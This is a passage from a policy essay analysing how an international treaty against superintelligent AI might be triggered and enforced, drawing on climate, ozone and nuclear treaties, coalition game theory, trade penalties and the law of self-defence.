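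The high seas treaty, which protects marine life in international waters, shows that a treaty can take effect after a set number of ratifications and still include a great power. It had 83 parties when it took effect on 17 January 2026, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* (2026). The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?* listed China and Japan among the recent additions. The approaching start date may have encouraged states to ratify, because a state that has only signed can attend the treaty's meetings as an observer but cannot vote. Pasifika TV's *Game-changing international ocean treaty comes into force* listed the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia as having signed but not ratified when the treaty began. But China could join this treaty without giving up anything comparable to its AI industry.

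A treaty can avoid binding only a few minor players if it takes effect only once the countries that ratify it account for a set share of the activity it limits. For the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited ozone-destroying chemicals, UNEP's *Article 16* gives 1 January 1989 as the earliest date for entry into force. Governments met the conditions in time, and those that had ratified by then accounted for more than 80% of world consumption. But the United States, one of the largest consumers, had pushed for the treaty and ratified it early, so the share requirement did not have to overcome a great power's resistance.

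Some simple arithmetic shows who can block such a treaty. Let *t* be the share that the treaty requires and *s* the share that one state holds. If that state refuses to join, everybody else can contribute at most 1 − *s*. It can therefore block the treaty alone whenever

1 − *s* < *t*

The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only if the states ratifying it held at least 55% of the emissions that counted toward the threshold. The United States held about 36%, so the other states, with 64%, could still bring the treaty into force after President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. But his refusal allowed Russia to block the treaty, because Russia held about 17% and the remaining states could reach only 47% without it. Russia took more than three years to ratify. In May 2004, before it did, the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President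 Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 used the same 55% threshold but applied it to global emissions. The United States and China accounted for about 38% of these, so the treaty could have taken effect without either. But they joined together in September 2016, other governments hurried to follow, and the agreement entered into force two months later.

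The same formula can be applied to AI by counting compute. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72% of the world's compute, China 10% and all other countries 18%. If a treaty required ratification by states with more than 28% of world compute, the United States could block it alone, and China could do the same if the threshold were above 90%. A coalition without either of them could not meet a threshold above 18%, even if every other state joined. If a treaty copied Montreal's two-thirds threshold, American ratification would be necessary, and it would be sufficient if a handful of small partners also ratified. China could not stop the treaty, though the American government would be very unlikely to let it take effect on those terms.

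### The test ban treaty's 44 vetoes

The negotiators of the test ban treaty wanted it to bind every state that might build a nuclear bomb. They listed 44 states that had taken part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, and required all of them to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force. This gave every state on the list a veto regardless of its size, including Bangladesh, Peru and what was then Zaire as well as the United States and China.

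According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), 179 states had ratified the treaty by the end of August 2026. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can enter into force had not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023.

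One state's refusal to ratify can also give another an excuse. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and Russia cited the American failure to ratify when it withdrew its own ratification, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. The war in Ukraine was probably a better explanation, but the American vote gave Russia a respectable one. The clause listing the states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect was meant to bring India in, but it gave India another grievance. India had already refused to join, and it objected during the negotiations to being listed because it regarded the clause as pressure on a sovereign state.

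The opposite mistake is to require so few ratifications that entry into force means almost nothing. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a ban on AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), well below what leading developers were already using in 2023. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so two countries such as Iceland and Malta could bring it into force even if it bound no one else.

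Such a low trigger would still bring the treaty into existence, with annual conferences where members could work on rules and invite others to join. But members would be bound while their competitors were not. They would have to give up large training runs, though most of them could not have afforded these anyway. A state with a growing AI industry, such as France or South Korea, would have more to lose and might stay out until the trigger was higher.

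Early members risk very little when a treaty takes effect only after named states ratify it. The United Kingdom could promise a halt that begins once the United States and China have both ratified, and then wait indefinitely. Such a promise is easier to obtain but reveals less about intentions, because a government that privately expects the condition to fail can sign as readily as one that wants it to succeed. A foreign ministry trying to judge British intentions would learn more from what Britain did in the meantime, such as training inspectors or writing the necessary powers into law.

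### Europe's conditional 30%

Climate policy provides the clearest test of a conditional commitment by a large group of states. In March 2007, EU leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 20% from 1990 levels by 2020, whatever others did. They offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to "comparable" reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. They hoped the offer would raise ambitions at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009.

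Governments left Copenhagen with a short political accord and no binding treaty. The United States pledged to cut its emissions by about 17% from 2005 levels, which was only a few per cent below 1990 levels. The pledge depended on legislation that the Senate never passed. China offered to reduce emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45%, so its total emissions could keep rising. In 2010 the European Commission concluded that other countries had not met the EU's conditions for raising its own target, and the EU kept to 20%.

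The word "comparable" caused part of the trouble, because EU leaders had set no formula for comparing a cut from 1990 with a cut from 2005, or an absolute cut with a relative one, and had appointed nobody to decide. Governments that disliked the 30% target could always say the condition was unmet. Poland, which relied heavily on coal, was among the firmest opponents. British, French and German ministers argued in 2010 for going to 30% anyway, partly because the recession had made it cheaper. The Commission had estimated in 2008 that the 20% target would cost 70 billion euros a year. Two years later it estimated 81 billion for a 30% cut.

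A conditional offer also gives leverage only if the other side badly wants what is being withheld, and this offer was too small for that. The extra ten percentage points amounted to roughly 1% of the world's emissions at the time, which would not have persuaded any American senator to accept a carbon price or any Chinese planner to accept a cap.

The EU's emissions were about a quarter below 1990 levels in 2019 and about 30% below in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. The EU came close to the higher, conditional target without ever having committed to it. The condition had protected Europe from a cost that was smaller than many governments had feared.

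Middle powers train so few frontier models that offering to stop would give them even less leverage. The offer might usefully reassure the United States and China that nobody would overtake them during a joint halt, but it would not give either country enough reason to stop. Its drafters would also have to avoid a phrase like "comparable efforts", because comparability is hard to judge for carbon dioxide emissions and would be harder to judge for AI safety.

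### Twenty per cent of output, twenty per cent of people

One proposed middle-power agreement would take effect only once its signatories represented at least 20% of the world's gross domestic product (GDP) and at least 20% of its population. Anyone could calculate whether this condition had been met. The agreement aims to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. Members would accept limits on AI research and development and use escalating penalties to press outsiders to do the same.

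The drafters' reasoning is sensible. Delaying entry into force would let states show one another that they are willing to act, without provoking a great power too early. No state would have to bear the treaty's burdens while the group was too weak to have much influence. They consider a 20% threshold high enough to put real pressure on the United States and China, but reachable without the support of either.

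The GDP clause is easy for a coalition of rich states to satisfy, but the population clause is not. World GDP was about $117 trillion in 2025 and world population about 8.2 billion, so members would need a combined GDP of roughly $23.4 trillion and a combined population of roughly 1.65 billion. The calculation uses the International Monetary Fund's GDP estimates, at market exchange rates, and the UN's population estimates. A year of growth would move the shares by about a percentage point at most.

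The first group is the 20 countries on the Finnish President's September 2026 list of signatories. Their leaders asked for testing and oversight but have not endorsed a ban on ASI, so the list only shows what an existing group of willing states would add up to. The second group is the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore.

| Group | GDP | Share of world GDP | Population | Share of world population | Result |
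|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 signatories, national governments only | $18 trillion | 15% | 0.50 billion | 6% | Fails both clauses |
| September 2026 signatories, counting the whole EU | $29 trillion | 25% | 0.78 billion | 9% | Fails on population |
| EU, UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore | $36 trillion | 31% | 0.77 billion | 9% | Fails on population |
| Both groups together, counting the whole EU | $40 trillion | 34% | 1.02 billion | 12% | Fails on population |
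| Second group plus the United States | $67 trillion | 57% | 1.11 billion | 14% | Fails on population |
| Second group plus India | $40 trillion | 34% | 2.23 billion | 27% | Activates |

The drafters surely did not intend the result in the row with the United States. If the United States joined the EU and the six other rich states, the members would account for more than half of the world's GDP and most of its AI compute, but the agreement would still not activate.

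India alone could make up the population shortfall, with nearly 1.5 billion people, about 18% of the world's total. Without India or a great power, the second group would need at least four more large states. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil would be enough, with a combined population of about 990 million. If both groups joined together, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil would be enough. None of these countries signed in September. South Africa, Türkiye and Kenya did, but together they have only about 210 million people.

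If the September signatories are counted as national governments, adding India would bring the group to 24% of the population, enough to meet that condition, but only about 19% of GDP. To meet the GDP condition, the group would need one more large economy, such as France or Japan.

India has no formal veto under the rule, because the rest of the world could reach 20% without it. In practice it would have something close to one, because recruiting four populous states takes more diplomacy than recruiting one, and each would set its own conditions. The governments of Indonesia or Nigeria may ask why they should give up a technology that richer states reached first, and they may want access to safe AI systems or money for data centres in return. A coalition could probably meet these terms, but it should expect to negotiate them before the agreement takes effect.

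The population clause may be worth this trouble if its purpose is to make the agreement look less like a club of rich countries or to leave developers fewer places to move. But population is a poor measure of leverage. The Netherlands, home of ASML, has about 0.2% of the world's people. A group could satisfy both clauses without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, and so without most of the chip supply chain outside the United States and China.

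The drafters could repair the rule by dropping the population clause or lowering it to 10%, which the two groups could meet together. They could also let ratification by either great power satisfy the clause. Alternatively, they could require ratification by any three of five states with important chip or equipment industries. Entry into force would then depend on industries the coalition could use, and the treaty would avoid the test ban treaty's problem because no single state would be indispensable.

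A trigger that needs India or four other populous states may also delay the treaty until it is too late to work. Recent environmental treaties took an average of four years to go from signature to entry into force, according to *The high seas biodiversity treaty*, an analysis by the French policy institute IDDRI. At that pace, a treaty that opened for signature in late 2027 would take effect in late 2031. The ASI proposal warns that pressure works best early, before a great power believes that superintelligence is within reach.

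### Duties that grow in stages

If a treaty has a single trigger for entry into force, its drafters must choose between binding a few states early and waiting for the states that matter. Several triggers would let them do both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a staged route for a coalition led by the United States and China, starting with transparency and confidence-building and ending with full limits on training. Middle powers could also use stages, but in a different order, with each stage depending on which states have joined.

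| Stage | Trigger | Duties for members |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Signature, with provisional application | Report serious AI incidents to one another; train inspectors; agree on test methods |
| First | Ten ratifications | Require independent tests before a frontier model goes on sale; register large data centres |
| Second | Ratification by the United States or China | Require notice before very large training runs; admit inspectors to the data centres that host them |
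| Third | Ratification by both | Ban training above an agreed amount of compute, with inspections |

The first two rows stay close to what governments have already asked for, but none has accepted the halt in the last row. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, shows how strict a full limit might be. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require states to report runs above 10²² before they start. It would also place any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors under international monitoring. The draft presents these numbers as guesses, and a real treaty would need a procedure for changing them, since better methods let developers get more from the same compute.

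The second stage is the hardest to design. A great power that ratified first would accept notice and inspection duties while its rival accepted none, so those duties must be light enough for one side to bear alone. Independent testing might be light enough, but a cap on American training runs with none on Chinese ones would not be, nor would inspections that exposed company secrets to the other side. The third stage avoids this problem because either country could ratify in advance without having to stop anything until the other had ratified too. A treaty could even let a great power ratify the third stage without the second.

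American ratification is hard to win because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The test ban won just under half. President Obama joined the Paris Agreement by executive action, which was much quicker but let President Trump withdraw from it twice. A staged AI treaty might accept either a Senate vote or a binding domestic law that imposes the same duties. It would also be wise to start the third stage only after inspectors had confirmed that they could check both countries, since a country could sign the treaty and still hide a data centre.

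Drafters also need to say what happens if a great power leaves. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless its text provides otherwise. The Paris Agreement stayed in force after both American withdrawals. For a climate treaty this is mostly an advantage. But if an AI treaty had no clause lifting its caps on training when a great power left, China might still be bound by them after the United States withdrew, and that prospect could keep China from joining. To address this, the third stage could lapse a year after either country gave notice of withdrawal, while the duty to test would continue for the remaining members.

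The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft does not recommend starting with smaller steps that keep a later shutdown possible. It says the danger is already out of hand and is unlikely to become much clearer before it is too late. If it is right about the timing, a staged treaty that waits for two reluctant governments could leave the world stuck at the first stage. But middle powers cannot impose the final stage by themselves. Under a staged treaty, Britain or Canada could begin training inspectors on the day it signed, and work on testing and inspection would still be useful if the great powers changed their minds.

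## Penalties and rewards meant to bring outsiders in

A staged treaty leaves each great power free to wait. A coalition could try to change that by penalizing powers that stay out or rewarding those that join. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in relation to pollution. Every country gains when others cut their emissions, so each would prefer that the others make the cuts.

### Why a coalition of the willing stays small

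Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, uses a standard model of an environmental treaty. Each country chooses an effort *q*, and *Q* is the sum of all countries' efforts. A country's payoff is

*bQ* − *cq*²/2

Here *b* is what each country gains from one unit of effort made anywhere, and *c* sets how fast the cost of its own effort rises. For AI, effort might mean the frontier training that a country gives up. The model rests on several assumptions:

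- All countries are identical.
- A unit of effort helps every country equally, whoever makes it, and the hundredth unit helps as much as the first.
- Effort gets harder, so that doubling it quadruples the cost.
- Each country decides for itself whether to join a single agreement. Members then choose the effort that is best for the members as a group, and outsiders choose what is best for themselves.
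- Members keep their promises, but if one leaves, the rest adjust their effort to suit the smaller group.
- Countries cannot pay or punish one another.

An outsider considers only its own benefit when choosing its level of effort, *q*. One more unit of effort brings it a benefit of *b* and costs it *cq*, so it stops at *q* = *b*/*c*. A coalition of *k* countries considers the benefit to all its members, so each member raises its effort to *q* = *kb*/*c*.

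Suppose one member leaves and cuts its effort to the outsider's level. It saves

(*b*²/2*c*) × (*k*² − 1)

But the remaining members also do less, because they have one country fewer to think of. The coalition's total effort falls from *k*² to (*k* − 1)², measured in units of *b*/*c*, while the leaver still contributes one unit. World effort therefore drops by 2(*k* − 1) units, which costs the leaver

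(*b*²/*c*) × 2(*k* − 1)

A member stays if the saving is no larger than the loss. Since *k*² − 1 equals (*k* − 1)(*k* + 1), that condition simplifies to

(*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0

which holds only when *k* is between one and three. The table shows the same result with *b* and *c* both set to 1.

| Members | Saved by leaving | Lost by leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Stay |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Indifferent |
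| 4 | 7.5 | 6 | Leave |
| 10 | 49.5 | 18 | Leave |

The saving grows with the square of the membership, while the loss grows only linearly. In a world of 20 such countries, total effort would be 20 units with no agreement, 26 with a coalition of three, and 400 if all 20 cooperated fully.

*Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024) reviews later research and reports much the same pattern, in which stable coalitions usually have at most three members and large ones form only when there is little to gain from cooperating. That is consistent with the long list of leaders who signed the September 2026 Call, which required almost nothing of them.

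The assumption that countries are identical fits AI badly. A big coalition of middle powers might well hold together, because its members have little frontier training to give up, but the countries whose restraint matters are the ones that would have to give up a lot.

### Paying countries to join

Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, drop two of these assumptions by allowing two types of country and letting members pay one another. If the types differ only in how much it costs them to cut pollution, payments add very little cooperation. If they differ in how much pollution harms them, one or two badly affected countries can pay many others to join, and the bigger the difference, the larger the coalition.

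This suggests that the governments most afraid of losing control of AI should pay the less worried ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement, proposes rewards of this kind. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and richer members would share costs with poorer ones. Such an offer might attract India, Indonesia or Nigeria. An offer that would attract the United States is hard to imagine, since it would have to cover whatever Americans expect to earn by continuing to develop AI.

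Payments can also split a coalition. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, gives an example in which three countries share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can make an agreement. Two of them can propose 110 each for themselves and 80 for the third, but the third can then tempt one of the two away with a better offer, and a majority can undo any other division in the same way. Nordhaus therefore leaves payments out of his scheme, apart from suggesting that the poorest countries need not take part.

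### Nordhaus's climate club

In Nordhaus's scheme, members agree on a minimum carbon price. To make staying out expensive, they put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members, regardless of how much carbon went into it.

Nordhaus analyzed the United States' decision whether to join the club at a carbon price of $25 a tonne, assuming all other rich countries were already members. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars per year.

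| Penalty tariff | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | +7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | +35.5 | −8.6 | +44.1 |

Without the tariff, the United States does better by letting others cut emissions. The tariff gives it two reasons to join. American exporters would otherwise lose equal access to members' markets, and as a member the United States could collect tariffs from the countries still outside.

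He then simulated 15 countries and regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. None joined without a tariff. At $25 a tonne, nine joined with a 1% tariff, and all 15 joined with a tariff of about 2%. At $50 a tonne, all but two joined with a 6% tariff. At $100 a tonne, some stayed out even with a 10% tariff. A higher carbon price steeply raises the cost of joining without raising the penalty for staying out.

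An AI coalition would face the same problem. A penalty big enough to make a government accept independent tests may be much too small to make it accept a halt. The 4% tariff cost the United States $15.6 billion a year, about 0.1% of its output at the time.

Nordhaus's results also depend on two features that an AI coalition would lack. First, a small tariff in his model slightly enriches the countries that impose it, because it pushes down the price of what they import, so they gain by carrying out the threat. A country that refuses to sell machines or memory chips loses the sales. Second, he assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and proposed changing trade law to forbid it. The United States and China would probably not accept a ban on retaliating against middle powers.

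Iverson thinks a small club would have this problem, and suggests asking less of outsiders than of members. Outsiders would avoid tariffs by adopting a carbon price equal to a fixed fraction of the members' average. If the United States and the EU are the members and outsiders match 43% of their price, the world achieves 32% of the ideal cut in emissions, compared with 9% under an ordinary club of the same two members and 7% with no club. Iverson's model also has stable cores made up of the EU and Britain, or the EU and Australia, although the EU and the United States would nearly agree on the larger pairing if they could make small payments.

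A similar rule for AI might have members ban the largest training runs but require only independent testing from outsiders who want to avoid penalties. An American government could accept testing without giving up the AI race, so testing is a more promising demand than a halt, though it would achieve much less.

The type of penalty matters as well as its size. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, find that border taxes based on the carbon in each product achieve only 3.4% of what ideal carbon pricing would. Nordhaus's explanation is that most emissions come from producing things that are not traded internationally. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a tax on imported carbon barely affects American power stations. A ban on importing AI services has the same weakness. It would hurt a company that sells a chatbot in Europe,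 but it would not affect a model that the company uses only internally to help design the next one.

Even very high tariffs may fail to bring in the countries that matter most. Bourany (2024) calculates that the best achievable climate club would charge non-members a 50% tariff and still not include Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria or Iran, all big fossil fuel producers. The United States and China are in the same position in AI, as its main developers.

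### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol is the best working example of penalties for outsiders. From 1990, its members had to ban imports of ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members, and later exports to them. They also agreed to stop importing refrigerators, aerosol cans and other products that contained the chemicals from non-members. They considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, but decided in 1993 that customs officers could not enforce such a ban. A country could avoid the trade bans without joining if it showed that it was keeping to the treaty's limits.

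Barrett argues that protecting the ozone layer would ordinarily be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country prefers to let others pay. In his view, the trade ban turned it into a coordination problem, in which each country wants to do what most others do.

A little algebra shows how that works. Let *T* be the value to a country of all its trade in the affected goods, *m* the share of that trade it does with members, and *d* the cost of obeying the treaty. If the country joins, it pays *d* and loses its trade with outsiders, (1 − *m*)*T*. If it stays out, it loses its trade with members, *mT*. Leaving aside any benefit to the ozone layer, it does better by joining when

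*m* ≥ ½ + *d*/2*T*

If the trade is worth 10 and obeying costs 2, the country joins once members account for 60% of its trade. Each new member raises that share for the countries still outside, so the coalition can grow quickly. Below 60%, the country would lose more from the ban and the cost of obeying as a member than from the ban as an outsider, so the coalition doesn't start growing. If obeying costs more than all the trade is worth, the required share is above 100% and no coalition is big enough.

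The Montreal Protocol covered most of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals from the start, which put it well above the tipping point. Complying was fairly cheap because chemical companies were developing substitutes. It also helped that governments rewarded developing countries for joining, setting up a fund in 1990 to pay their extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. South Korea also joined in 1992, partly to protect its exports. Every UN member state had ratified by 2009.

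A coalition against frontier AI development would start without the United States or China, and would ask both to give up something they value far more than a refrigerant.

### The proposed agreement against superintelligence

The agreement with the 20% thresholds for output and population is the most detailed attempt to build such a coalition anyway. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, attributes it to Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign on AI safety. Members would accept monitoring of their own AI research under verification rules like those Scher and colleagues drafted, and would also impose measures on non-members.

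| Measure | Who faces it |
|---|---|
| Export controls on AI hardware and software | Non-members |
| Restrictions on selling AI services to members | Non-members |
| Tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions | Anyone pursuing dangerous AI research outside the verification rules |
| Broad embargoes, then full economic isolation | Anyone whose research crosses more serious red lines |
| Force, which members would justify as self-defence | Anyone whose research is so dangerous that the coalition treats it as an imminent threat |

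The heavier penalties depend on what a non-member does, as they did under the ozone treaty. A non-member such as Brazil, which has no frontier laboratory, would therefore face only restrictions on AI goods and services.

The drafters cite the chemical and nuclear weapons treaties as precedents for the trade restrictions. The chemical weapons treaty is a somewhat encouraging example. It bars members from trading certain chemicals with non-members, and American chemical companies, worried about lost exports, lobbied the Senate to approve it. The United States ratified in April 1997, four days before the treaty took effect. But it had already decided to destroy its own stockpile, so joining required it to give up little.

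Members would publish a schedule of penalties in advance so that outsiders could see which research would bring which response. All members would apply each penalty together, so that an outsider that retaliated would have to spread its retaliation over the whole coalition instead of targeting one member.

The League of Nations made a similar threat. Its Covenant required all members to cut off trade at once with any member that went to war in breach of its rules, but by 1921 they had agreed that each government would decide for itself whether a breach had occurred. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League imposed sanctions but left out oil, partly because Britain and France feared pushing Mussolini towards Hitler and partly because the United States, a major oil exporter, was not a member. Italy won the war, and the League lifted the sanctions in the summer of 1936. An AI coalition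 would need somebody to rule that a laboratory had crossed a red line, even though the laboratory would be hiding the evidence. Its members would then have to carry out an expensive threat against a far stronger opponent than Italy.

### How the coalition is supposed to grow

The drafters expect each new member to encourage others to join, because trade restrictions make membership more attractive and staying out more costly as the group grows. Eventually the United States or China might see that it could badly damage the other by joining, which would leave the last holdout isolated from the rest of the world.

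The formula above allows a rough check of this tipping-point logic. Together, the two groups of likely members considered earlier produce about 34% of world output, counting the whole EU. If their share of other countries' trade is roughly the same, it is well under half, so under a general embargo a country would lose more trade by joining than by staying out. With China inside, the share would be about 51%. The embargo might then start to give the United States a reason to join, but only after China had joined for some other reason.

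Third countries would also have reason to hesitate because, if the coalition embargoed both the United States and China, every member would have to give up trade with economies that together produce more than 40% of the world's output. Joining would become less attractive as the coalition moved to harsher penalties. Brazil, which sells more to China than to any other country, would want to know how likely an embargo was before it signed.

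The calculation looks better if the coalition restricts only goods of which it supplies a very large share, which is presumably why the proposal starts with AI hardware. The Dutch monopoly on chip-printing machines is an extreme case. A targeted ban costs members less than a general one, though the harm to an American or Chinese developer would depend on how many chips the developer already has.

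Leicht credits the drafters with being honest about what it would take to change the great powers' behaviour, but he criticises the resulting plan as "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" that richly rewards any member who defects. He also considers it impossible to sell to a politically mixed group of governments. His point about off-ramps is a good one, because a penalty only works as leverage if the target knows how to end it. Here the target would have to join a verification regime that halts its most valuable industry, which is a very demanding condition. A coalition could offer something easier, such as suspending sanctions while inspectors checked a single laboratory.

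### The self-defence claim and the UN Charter

The proposal's most severe measure would have members recognise extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. They could then claim a right to strike first in extreme cases.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The developer uses no force against the countries that would strike it, and usually intends them no harm.

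Some lawyers accept that a state may act against an attack that is about to happen. The usual starting point is a British raid in 1837 on the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels from the American side of the border. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote afterwards that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". *Rules and Commentaries on Jus ad Bellum* lists several attempts to set out the law. One of them, the Chatham House principles on self-defence, is somewhat broader and lets a government consider how grave the threat is and whether it would come without warning, as well as how soon it would come.

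This is the best legal argument for the proposal. If a superintelligent system could disable every defence within days of its creation, the last chance to act might come before anything resembling an attack. But the argument requires a court, or at least other governments, to accept several disputed predictions about a system that does not exist. Even the broader view is about an attack by somebody, so it is difficult to apply to a laboratory accident.

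The closest precedent is discouraging. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it had started operating, and argued that it could not wait until Iraq had a bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid, even though the reactor was a more familiar kind of danger than an AI training run and Iraq had declared itself at war with Israel.

The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website tries to limit such attacks. Its *Article XII* also invokes Article 51 and would allow sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. Any action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. Members would agree not to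 treat such an action as aggression.

That last promise might have some effect between parties, but under the law of treaties an agreement cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it. For a coalition of middle powers, the likeliest targets would be the United States and China, which have not joined. The UN Charter also overrides any conflicting treaty, so members could not create a new exception to the ban on force by agreement among themselves. They could not expect the Security Council to authorise a strike either, because the United States and China each have a veto.

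The milder penalties have a firmer legal basis. *Non-forcible Measures and the Law of Self-defence* notes that economic sanctions are unlikely to count as force, although they may break trade or investment agreements. A coalition would have to defend its embargoes under the security exceptions in trade law, but disputes of that kind are ordinary. A cyber operation that physically destroyed a data centre would be much harder to justify legally.

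Another, more practical objection is that writing the claim down could cause the kind of war that the drafters want to prevent. Once several dozen governments had declared that dangerous AI research justified a first strike, the United States and China could each use that argument to justify attacking the other's laboratories. Another state might even use it against Mistral in France.

### A racer who expects to win

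Climate economists assume that countries weigh moderate costs against moderate benefits. A government racing towards superintelligence may believe it is competing for permanent military and economic dominance, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. If it values that advantage at one year of American output, about $31 trillion, and thinks it has a one in ten chance of winning, the race is worth $3.1 trillion to it, roughly 200 times the yearly penalty in Nordhaus's example. A government that valued the advantage at many years of output would accept almost any embargo.

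The drafters concede that even complete economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach. This creates a tension in the proposal, because the belief that makes such strong penalties seem justified would also make a racer ignore them.

The belief may be wrong. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists reasons for and against it, and one reason against is that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. If governments became convinced of that, they would expect to gain less from superintelligence, and ordinary penalties would have more effect. But deterrence depends on what governments believe, and a coalition cannot rely on other governments being well informed.

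*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an American race to superintelligence would be extremely dangerous for the United States itself, because it could lead to war between the great powers or to loss of control over the system. The paper derives this danger from the same assumptions that motivate the race, that superintelligence would bring decisive military power and that states put survival first. In this view, the two rivals face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too. If this is right, the most useful thing middle powers could supply is a credible way to check that both rivals are holding back, and penalties would be secondary.

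Barrett's paper helps explain when fear of disaster is enough. In an experiment it discusses, players in groups of six received 40 euros each and could pay up to 4 euros into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached 120 euros, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each had a 90% chance of losing everything. Only five of the ten groups reached the target, although paying 20 euros each would have left every player with 20, compared with an expected 4 if nobody paid. The players were not allowed to talk. Barrett argues that a treaty would have solved their problem easily, because nobody gains by letting a certain disaster happen.

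The result changes when nobody knows where the threshold is. Each player can then hope that a little less effort will make no difference, and cooperation normally collapses. Barrett finds that uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be harms cooperation much less than uncertainty about the threshold that triggers it. This is a problem for AI agreements because researchers disagree about which capabilities would be too dangerous and how much compute it would take to reach them. A treaty could set a cautious limit on training, but a government that doubted the number would still be tempted to go slightly over it.

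A single outsider can also do more harm with AI than with climate change. A country that stays out of a climate treaty adds its own emissions, but everyone else's cuts keep most of their benefit. With AI, MIRI warns that a single reckless project could cancel out every member's caution. An agreement that only some countries join is therefore worth much less, and its members have a strong motive to abandon it if they think an outsider is about to succeed.

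Late penalties could even speed up the race. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off oil to Japan to stop its expansion in Asia. Japan imported most of its oil from America. Its leaders calculated how long their reserves would last and decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies before those reserves ran out. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. A chip embargo could put an AI developer in a similar position. MIRI considers it an advantage that AI chips wear out and become obsolete, because the stock outside a coalition would gradually shrink. But a government that expected its chips to lose their value within a few years would have a reason to use them for one enormous training run straight away.

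MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that deterrence cannot work because enough powerful actors will be convinced they can win, so a coalition must make unsafe superintelligence impossible to build. It compares this coalition to a wartime alliance between rivals and treats the United States and China as its probable leaders. Middle powers could hardly block development by themselves, because they cannot physically control data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

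### The drafters' case for acting early

The drafters' main answer is that the coalition should form before the great powers reach that state of mind. They argue that diplomatic and economic pressure may be enough early on. Their earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, argues that middle powers will lose much of their diplomatic leverage if companies in the United States and China automate large parts of their economies. A country that needs fewer foreign workers, suppliers and customers has less to lose from an embargo.

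One of the plan's drafters has also replied to critics online. Asked what would happen if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, the drafter accepted the concern and said it was why the plan included extreme measures. The drafter would be surprised if a coalition formed so quickly that it never had to use any of its penalties. In the worse cases, the drafter said, economic pressure might slow the great powers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. The drafter also admitted that the first version had not dealt with American pressure on individual members, and suggested heavy penalties for leaving the coalition.

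Economic pressure might slow an American programme somewhat, particularly if it interrupted the supply of new chips. The idea of using that time to build a military deterrent is far less convincing, because most possible members depend on the United States for their defence and rearmament takes years.

Starting early does give more leverage, but early penalties are politically difficult. The evidence of danger is weakest then, so voters would be asked to accept losses to prevent something many of them do not expect. A government might get round this by agreeing on the schedule of penalties now and delaying the expensive ones until inspectors reported a specific breach. It could start with the least expensive measure, such as refusing to license AI services from companies that had not allowed independent tests.

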